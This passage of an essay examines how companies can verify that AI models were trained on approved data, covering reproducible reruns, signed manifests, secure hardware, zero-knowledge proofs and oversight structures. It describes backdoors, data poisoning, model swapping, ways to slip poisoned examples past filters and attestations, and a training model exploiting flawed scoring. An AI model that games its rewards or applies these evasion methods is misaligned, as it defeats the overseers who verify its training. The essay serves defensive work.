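With the log, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's to the last bit for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. One test trained an image model with 23 million weights from scratch, and the other fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 117 million weights on Shakespeare. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step, out of the millions of values the trainer logged, and none when both sides rounded more coarsely.

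The researchers also made it possible to settle a dispute without a third person repeating the whole run. Both sides hash each checkpoint, then hash the hashes in pairs until one is left. If their final hashes match, all the checkpoints match. If not, they compare the hashes one level down to see which half contains the first difference, then do the same within that half. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten such comparisons find the first one that differs. A judge can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, which will either expose a dishonest engineer or clear an honest one who was falsely accused.

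Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The GPT-2 log took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes per step for saving the weights themselves. The researchers have yet to address training spread across many GPUs, so the method can't be used on most large models for now.

The trainer could also influence the model slightly by recording false rounding choices in the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that he could only choose among models that differ by a few roundings, all trained on the approved data, and that he couldn't implant a backdoor of his choice this way. They call a full analysis important future work.

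### Open-1B

In September 2026, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues extended exact reruns to a much larger training run in *OPEN-1B*. They work at Gensyn, a company building a market for AI computing power. According to *Verde*, Gensyn's page about its verification system, the market needs a way to check the work of suppliers nobody has reason to trust. Gensyn therefore has a commercial interest in showing that such checks work.

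The model, Open-1B, has 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn pretrained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for almost 28 days. Gensyn released the full dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every hundredth step, a hash for every step, and a program that lets anyone rerun a step and compare the result. The program works on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and recent Apple computers, and the results have to match exactly.

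A single computer can repeat the work of 48 GPUs by doing each GPU's share in turn and adding up the gradients in the order that the cluster used. This works only because Gensyn fixed every such order beforehand, with a library of mathematical operations called RepOps. RepOps also removes smaller differences between chips. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes all other chips do the same. The order of the data also doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. The engineers had to restart the run several times, and each time they confirmed that the repeated steps produced the same hashes as before.

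At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to rerun a typical step and about two and a half years to rerun all 80,957. A laptop would take far longer. Gensyn therefore divides the work among many volunteers. If they choose steps at random, they need about 243,000 reruns for any given step to have a 95% chance of being checked. Assigning each step to someone would take a third as many. Checkpoints exist only for every hundredth step, so checking a step in between presumably also means rerunning the steps since the previous checkpoint.

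Making training exactly reproducible made it about five times as slow as with ordinary software on all 48 GPUs, and almost seven times as slow once the time for hashing each step is included. Ordinary software could have processed the same 400 billion tokens in about four days. To save time, Gensyn used a coarse 8-bit number format for much of the work, and the model had a noticeably higher error than a version trained in the usual 16-bit format. It scores below OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, mainly because Gensyn trained it on only a tenth as much data.

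RepOps is proprietary, which is a bigger weakness for an audit. Anyone who uses Gensyn's program checks a model with the same library that trained it, so hidden behaviour in the library would affect both runs equally. Another team could write its own software that performs the operations in the same order. If the hashes still matched, the evidence would be much stronger.

The release is still a clear improvement on the memorisation test. An undeclared document changes at least one training step, and a single honest volunteer who reruns that step will get a different hash, however small the change. But the run covers only pretraining, and Gensyn has not shown the same for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where an insider would find it easier to tamper.

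### What a full rerun costs

Rerunning a large company's pretraining would roughly double its computing bill. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Time is less of a problem, because a verifier with the checkpoints can rerun all the segments at once, each from its own starting checkpoint.

Repeating the training of a small model is now very cheap. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, pretrained a model with 3.8 billion weights on 65 billion tokens as an evening project. The training run took 43 hours on eight rented B200 GPUs, at about $2.90 per GPU-hour.

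Suppose Larkfield fine-tunes a model of this size on its 102,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Those 102 million tokens are about 0.16% of what Vergnes used, so training on them once would cost less than $2. If exact reproducibility made training take seven times as long, it would cost about $11. For a model with a hundred times as many weights, it would cost roughly $1,100, which a company could pay for every change it makes.

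The next table compares this with larger runs, at $3 per GPU-hour. The GPU time for the reinforcement learning run comes from OpenRSI, a project that tests how well AI agents can do AI research. The last two rows are estimates. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses, and the table assumes that an H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, close to what Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary software on one machine. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a model that has 67 billion weights but uses only about 2 billion of them for each token.

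| Training to repeat | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's fine-tuning, 3.8 billion weights | 0.5 | $2 |
| Vergnes's pretraining, 3.8 billion weights | 344 | $1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, 122 billion weights | 20,864 | $63,000 |
| Open-1B pretraining, with exact reproducibility | 32,000 | $96,000 |
| Snowball pretraining, 10 trillion tokens | 83,000 | $250,000 |
| Banerjee and Aarne's imagined model, 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens | 2 billion | $6 billion |

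The last figure assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token. A model built like Snowball would cost much less, and newer chips would also lower the price. Even so, few companies would spend that much twice. Rerunning ten segments out of a thousand would still cost about $60 million.

For most models, then, the realistic option is to repeat only the fine-tuning. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, that would take about 2% of the computation used for pretraining, judging by the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning can take much more computation. The run in the table used more GPU time than the 18,432 hours that OpenRSI also lists for a series of small pretraining runs.

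Access is another obstacle for a verifier from outside the company, because she needs the data, the code and the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests handing the whole transcript to a data centre that both sides trust. Partial reruns there could check practically any property of the training run. A reviewer inside the company may already have everything she needs.

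### What a perfect match proves

If Larkfield's reviewer reruns the whole fine-tuning and gets the same hash as the engineer, she knows that the approved checkpoint, data, code and settings produce exactly these weights. If the engineer had secretly trained on 300 more conversations or edited the file, the hashes would almost certainly differ. The match therefore ties the weights to what was approved, as a hash comparison does for a prompt, and she has a complete list of what went into the change. If she reruns only ten segments of the training, a match proves this only for those segments.

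A match doesn't show that the data was safe. If the engineer's 2,000 conversations contain a backdoor, the rerun will reproduce it exactly. It will also reproduce the effects of poison that looks harmless, such as the number lists that trained a model to prefer owls. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit lets people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in a model. That claim is too strong, because an auditor who has confirmed every example may still not know what a model will learn from them together.

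Repeating only the fine-tuning also leaves the starting checkpoint unexamined. If someone planted a loyalty during pretraining, the engineer's model and the reviewer's copy would both inherit it, and their hashes would match. A company could reduce this risk by rerunning the pretraining once for each base model and relying on the result for every later fine-tuning. But a company that bought or downloaded its base model usually has no pretraining transcript to rerun.

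A match also doesn't reveal tampering with software that both sides use. A modified training library could add its own examples during every run, including the reviewer's. She can guard against this by building the software herself from reviewed source code, or by using a separate implementation that gives the same bits.

An exact rerun still stops the insider from using his easiest method, which is to show the reviewer one dataset and train on another. To influence the model through fine-tuning data, he would have to put his examples in the dataset the reviewer sees, where a person, a filter or a later investigation might find them.

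## Signed records, secure hardware and who controls them

Rerunning the training is an expensive way to find out which data an engineer used. Larkfield could instead have its training software log a hash of every file it loads. If the engineer can't change the software or the log, his reviewer can use the log to check whether he added 300 conversations that he showed nobody, rather than having to work it out from the weights.

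Saved records also let a company undo a mistake. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was exploiting flaws in how its tasks were scored. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behavior began, and changed the tasks. Going back to the checkpoint meant that the company didn't have to find the behavior in the weights and remove it.

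### One fine-tuning run from start to finish

A digital signature shows who approved a file. Each approver has a private key, a secret number that only she should know, and her software combines it with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with her public key, a matching number that she publishes, but nobody can forge one without the private key. At Larkfield, a signed record of the engineer's fine-tuning run could work like this:

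1. The engineer submits his 2,000 new conversations, along with the name of the model that wrote them, his prompt and his code. The storage system hashes each conversation and keeps the files where nobody can overwrite them.
2. A script removes duplicates and mixes in the 100,000 old conversations. The system logs the hash of the data before and after, and the hash of the script.
3. Two colleagues review the material and sign a manifest, a list with the hashes of the final data, the training code, the settings and the starting checkpoint.
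4. The training service checks both signatures and loads only files whose hashes are on the manifest. It signs every checkpoint it saves, together with the manifest's hash.
5. After testing, two people sign the final checkpoint for release.
6. Each server hashes the weights before loading them, refuses any file without the right signatures, and repeats the check at intervals.

| Step | What it proves | What an insider could still do |
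|---|---|---|
| Hashing the data | Nobody has changed the files since he submitted them | Submit poisoned conversations, or lie about how he made them |
| Logging the script | This script turned one dataset into the other | Hide a harmful rule in the script |
| Two approvals | The holders of two keys accepted exactly this material | Fool both colleagues, or recruit one and steal the other's key |
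| Signed checkpoints | The training service made these weights from the listed material | Tamper with the service or steal its key |
| Release approval | The holders of two keys chose these weights | Rely on a backdoor that the tests don't trigger |
| Server check | The file on the server is the approved one | Change the prompt, or send some customers to a different server |

The script usually gets too little attention. If it deleted every old conversation in which a customer criticises the chief executive, a reviewer who read only the 2,000 new conversations would not notice. She could catch the deletion by reading the script or the list of deleted examples. She could also run the script again and compare the results, because software that sorts and filters text normally gives the same output each time.

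The training service has to log what it actually loads, because even honest engineers can be wrong about this. Anthropic found that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid because such training could teach a model to hide its thinking. Several software misconfigurations caused the error, so a manifest listing only what the engineers intended to load would not have shown it.

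The last step guards against model swapping, which means replacing the approved model with a poisoned one trained separately. Banerjee and Aarne consider checking hashes and signatures the most promising defence. They are less worried about crude edits to the weights, such as adding random noise, because these raise the model's error well above the level logged at earlier checkpoints. A carefully fine-tuned substitute would not raise the error this way, but its hash would still differ from the approved model's.

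They also warn that someone could replace the system prompt with one that contains a backdoor's trigger. The servers therefore have to check the prompt as well as the weights. Otherwise, an insider could plant a backdoor during training and activate it later with one line of text.

### What a complete record would hold

Banerjee and Aarne would like companies to record far more than Larkfield does. For every weight update, the record might include the weights before and after, the gradient, the optimizer state, the settings, the error, the random seeds and the batch of data. They admit this would probably create major storage problems.

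A rough calculation shows how major. At two bytes per weight, one copy of their imagined model with 5 trillion weights takes up 10 terabytes. If training took 100,000 updates, saving the weights after each would require

10 terabytes × 100,000 = 1 million terabytes

and the gradients and optimizer states would come on top. Hashes of the same 100,000 copies, at 64 characters each, would fit into 6.4 megabytes. But nobody can recover weights from a hash, so an investigator who had only the hashes would have to repeat the training from the nearest saved checkpoint. Gensyn's mix of hashes and occasional checkpoints for Open-1B is a practical compromise.

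Records of the data are smaller and address the problem that the owl experiment exposed. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to record the web address and collection time of pretraining text, and the name of the model that generated each synthetic example. Companies would also store datasets in several places on media that can't be overwritten, rehash the copies periodically, and require several people to approve any change. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording everyone who handled data bought from outside suppliers, but say that methods for making such records credible need more research.

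Most of the other measures need engineers more than researchers. Banerjee made this point about tamper-proof logs and approval by several people in an earlier post, *Secretly loyal AIs*, where he also mentioned that they reduce productivity. He and Aarne write in their report that this friction keeps companies from adopting such measures. That seems right for a company that changes its models every week, since the measures would delay every change to guard against an insider attack that might never happen.

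A running model can be checked against a fixed hash, but a model in training is harder to verify because each update produces new weights that have no approved hash. The record therefore depends on the training service that signs the checkpoints, and an engineer who administers that service's machines might be able to alter the record.

### Chips that sign what they ran

Secure hardware moves the signing into the processor. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip. When a protected program starts, the chip hashes it and isolates its memory from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's own software. The program can then ask the chip for an attestation, a signed statement that covers the program's hash and a short value supplied by the program:

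attestation = signature of [H(program), H(data, starting weights, new weights)]

Larkfield's reviewer would build the training program from source code she had read and compare its hash with the first part. She would then compare the second part with the manifest and the new weights. If everything matched, and the manufacturer confirmed that the key belonged to a genuine chip, she would know which program had produced the new weights and from which data. She wouldn't have to rerun the training, so rounding differences between chips wouldn't matter.

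A finished model can run under this protection with little slowdown. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer it. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) tested its speed and found that it slowed typical requests to a language model by less than 7%, and hardly slowed the largest models at all. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the GPU. Training on thousands of GPUs moves much more data between machines, so these figures may not apply there.

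Secure hardware is weakest against someone who can touch the machine. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues described an attack called *TEE.fail*. They put a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations. With these keys, they could also fake evidence that NVIDIA's GPUs were running in protected mode. An insider with a stolen key could train on unapproved data and sign a statement claiming to have used the approved set. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such physical attacks.

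When a developer rents its computers, another company's staff have physical access to them. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Amazon and Google staff could extract Claude's weights from their data centres without much difficulty, though at great risk to the companies' business and reputation. This is a critic's inference, and the post gives no evidence that anyone has stolen weights this way. Tampering with attestations would require the same kind of access.

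Anthropic considered studying whether it could use such hardware throughout the development of its models. *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans, lists the study as a candidate project in February 2026. By April the company had chosen two others, a trial of extremely secure working conditions and a method for tying a model's output to its weights.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

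A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a verifier check mathematically how a model was trained, without having to trust the chip. The trainer first publishes commitments to the data and the weights, which work like hashes but reveal nothing about the contents. The trainer then gives the verifier a short proof that running the agreed training procedure on the committed data produces the committed weights, without revealing anything else.

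In simplified form, the method turns every addition and multiplication of the training run into an equation, then combines all of them into a single claim that two polynomials, f and g, are equal. If the trainer cheated anywhere, f and g differ, and two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. Once the trainer has committed himself to both, the verifier picks a point at random from p possibilities and checks whether f and g agree there. The chance that a false claim passes is at most

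d / p

For polynomials of degree one million and 2⁶¹ possible points, the chance that two different polynomials agree at a randomly chosen point is less than one in two trillion. The verifier can therefore check one point instead of repeating millions of operations, as a retraining check would.

Producing a proof of training takes the trainer far more work than checking it takes a reviewer. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested an image model with 10 million weights. Proving a single update on 16 pictures took about 15 minutes. Checking the proof took 0.13 seconds, however long the training had been.

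At that speed, Larkfield's 102,000 conversations would need 6,375 updates of 16 examples each, and the proof would take 66 days for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 3.8 billion would take 69 years, even assuming that a 1,000-token conversation is no harder to handle than one small picture. Rerunning the same training costs a few dollars. Newer proof methods may be much faster, but they would have to be about 25,000 times as fast to finish in a day.

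Proofs about a finished model are closer to being useful. *zkLLM* (2024) proved one complete run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That is too long for a customer to wait for an answer, but a company could prove a few randomly chosen answers each day as evidence that it had not swapped the model.

A company could use these proofs to satisfy a regulator without revealing its data but, as with a retraining check, a match wouldn't show that the data was safe. Someone would still have to read the data, or prove separately that it passed a particular filter.

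### Three levels of company security

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson sorts companies into three levels, Plan C, Plan B and Plan A, by how much of this they do.

| Level | What the company does | The insider's easiest route |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Audits the trained model | Replace the audited model with another one |
| Plan B | Also prevents anyone from swapping the weights or prompt of a widely used model | Add poisoned data that nobody has recorded |
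| Plan A | Also tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way | Write poisoned data that passes the filters and audits |

Davidson suspected that the leading companies were then at Plan C, but he gave no survey of company practice to support this. If he was right, most of the research on poisoned data was irrelevant for the time being, because an insider could fine-tune a loyal model, or just write a loyal prompt, and deploy it without any audit. As Davidson says, better audits can't stop that.

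Davidson regards Plan B as a stopgap. He expects companies to adopt it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He thinks they will more likely than not reach Plan A before poisoned data could cause a catastrophe, because very capable AI would speed up the engineering. He also thinks attackers could get around Plan B. An attacker could copy a half-trained model, fine-tune the copy to be loyal, calculate the difference between the two sets of weights, and search for innocent-looking examples that would push the original model in that direction. Davidson suggests treating any data created partway through a training run with extra caution.

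Anthropic has since started working on both of the missing parts. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype that works on its production systems and checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company had also begun signing all the text that its models exchange with its internal systems, which had already exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic said it started the project because sophisticated attackers might alter a model after training to serve their own goals. The prototype is a step from Plan C towards Plan B, although Anthropic has not said that every answer is checked.

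Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Reaching this goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", would be a step towards Plan A. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computers, and was simple to disable. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it had tested one key component of its training monitor, not the full system, against deliberate evasion.

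Anthropic used an AI-based process to check a representative sample of its fine-tuning data and scoring rules for serious conflicts with the published principles for its models. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and in October the company said it had stopped running it routinely. That decision is reasonable if the concern is honest mistakes, but the result is weak evidence that no careful insider has tampered with the data. The process looked for egregious problems that Claude could recognise, and the sample would probably miss a few hundred well-disguised examples.

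OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written more about theft than about tampering. In May 2024, OpenAI called for GPUs that prove their identity before they receive the key to encrypted weights. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets security levels according to the harm that stolen weights could do. In April 2025, Google's security engineers released a tool for signing model files, which lets users check whether a model has changed since its developer signed it. Measures like these make it harder to swap a model's weights, but a signature on finished weights doesn't show what data went into them.

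### When the insider is in charge

All of these records depend on someone honest controlling the keys, but executives can often override security controls. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives another reason to worry about executives: they will be among the last people to lose their jobs once AI does the research.

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive wants the chatbot to favour her. She could tell the two approvers to sign. Requiring two signatures helps only if the signers decide separately. If each had a 20% chance of giving in to pressure, and neither influenced the other, the chance that both gave in would be

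0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

But both signers work for her. If the second always made the same decision as the first, the chance would be 20%, the same as with one signature.

She could also have someone edit the log afterwards, which is the easiest abuse to prevent. If the log links its entries by hash, as Git does, the company only has to send the latest hash every day to somebody she doesn't control. But that hash can't reveal a training run that nobody logged, so the servers must also refuse to load weights that aren't in the log.

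Her best option is to break no rules. She could decide that praise for the company's leadership is part of the product, have her staff write conversations that include it, and approve them as the official dataset. Every hash would match and every signature would be genuine. The log would accurately record her decision, but it would protect customers only if someone with the power to object read it.

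xAI's Grok incident of May 2025 is a reminder that even an ordinary review procedure can fail when someone has enough access to go around it. Banerjee and Aarne point to Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as companies where leaders with little accountability committed fraud for years. None of them was an AI company, but in each case the firm had auditors, regulators or a board that could have looked more closely.

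### Who should review the reviewers

Four groups could hold a key or a copy of the log. They have quite different strengths:

| Group | Access | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewers | Full and daily | High | Low, because executives decide their pay and careers |
| Board | Mostly what managers choose to show it | Usually low on training methods | Moderate, since it can dismiss the chief executive but may owe its seats to her |
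| Outside auditors | Whatever the contract allows | High, but few people have it | Moderate, since the company usually pays them |
| Regulators | Whatever the law allows | Uneven | High towards the company, low towards their own government |

Every arrangement needs staff, because only they can read new training data every day, but they make mistakes under pressure. In spring 2026, Anthropic produced reinforcement learning tasks faster than its review system could handle. In April it froze all changes for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and required each repaired task to be approved again. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

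A board has the authority that staff lack. It can't read 2,000 conversations before every release, but it could require a report each time someone overrides the approval process. Anthropic shares its full safety roadmap with its board, all full-time employees and the trust that oversees the company, and publishes a redacted version. Sharing the full roadmap this widely makes it harder for one executive to quietly abandon a promised safeguard.

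Outside auditors have the technical knowledge to question what staff tell them, but they also need enough access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for choosing external reviewers of its risk reports and for what they can access. The company also plans a proposal, due in mid-December 2026, on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies. It is meant to cover who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how to protect their independence. These are the right questions, because an auditor whom the company can replace has a reason to avoid criticizing it.

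Regulators can demand access even if the chief executive objects. Anthropic has proposed rules that would treat the "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. An executive who changed the weights could argue that her own approval made the change authorised. A rule aimed at insiders would have to specify whose approval counts, and exclude approval by the person who benefits.

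A sensible division of oversight would give each group the work it can do well. Staff would read the data, and an outside auditor would keep a copy of the log and hold one of the keys needed for a release. The software would report overrides directly to the board, and a regulator could demand the records if something went wrong. An executive who wanted to give the model a secret loyalty would have to deceive or win over people who don't all depend on her.

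### Secrecy, speed and the power to say no

Companies have good reasons not to show their training data to many people. It contains trade secrets and sometimes customers' private messages, and an attacker who knows how the filters work can write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting knowledge of the filters between teams, so that no employee understands the whole process. They concede that this could make the filters worse, and that it concentrates power in the few researchers who know how everything fits together. Those researchers are also insiders, whom the measure is meant to guard against. Letting an outsider inspect everything on the company's premises, without taking copies, seems less risky.

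Delay is a more serious objection. Anthropic's freeze lasted about a month, and its wider security effort in 2026 temporarily took roughly 150 product engineers away from other work. A rival that skipped these measures would release its models sooner. A company also can't wait two days for a signature when its chatbot has begun to insult people. Larkfield could let any one engineer immediately restore an earlier approved version, while still requiring two approvals for anything new. An insider could do little with this power, because he could restore only models that others had already accepted.

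The power to approve releases and data can also be abused. A reviewer could block a release to win an unrelated argument, leak what she has seen, or approve a friend's poisoned data. If she controls the filter, she could weaken it. Companies can limit these risks by letting reviewers reject material but not change it, logging their decisions like everyone else's, and rotating the job. Anthropic already requires two people to authorise some sensitive actions to help protect its model weights from theft, and the same principle suits reviewers. Even then, an outside reviewer may have interests of its own, as a dispute between Anthropic and the US government illustrates.

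### A customer that distrusted the developer

In 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, excluded Anthropic's Claude from its systems as a supply chain risk. The dispute began over the terms of use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department wanted contracts to permit any lawful use of AI, but Anthropic kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic rejected the department's final demand on 26 February. Less than a week later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a significant risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

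Part of the government's argument in court was about Anthropic's power over its own model. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports a government lawyer's worry that the company "will manipulate the software". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at a hearing in May raised the concern that Claude is opaque. One of them, Gregory Katsas, said, "The model is unpredictable." Axios noted that this is true of AI models in general. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a dissatisfied department could stop buying the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

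On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk in continued use of Claude. The court did not find that Anthropic had tampered with anything. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the opinion treated weighing the risks of a new technology as the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented.

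There are strong reasons to doubt that the department really feared sabotage. A federal court in California, ruling on a parallel designation under another law, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The court noted that officials had considered forcing Anthropic to supply them, kept negotiating a contract with it right after the designation, and were still discussing using its newest model for sensitive work. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive branch.

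Whatever the motive, the majority accepted that a customer may treat a developer's influence over its model as a danger in itself. Signed records could have addressed part of that concern. If the department ran Claude on its own computers and kept the hash of the version it had tested, Anthropic could not change the weights without the department knowing. But the hash would not reveal behaviour that Anthropic had already trained into the model. It would not have settled the dispute over the terms of use either, and the government's lawyer told the court that she also feared future restrictions.

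To check how Claude was trained, the department would need Anthropic's data and training records. That access would show the government in detail how to plant a secret loyalty, and governments are among the parties most likely to want a model secretly loyal to them. Banerjee and Aarne mention that, without this access, the government could still depend less on any one developer by buying models from several companies and having the models check each other's work. This would help against an insider at one company, but it would help less if the models had learned from the same poisoned text.
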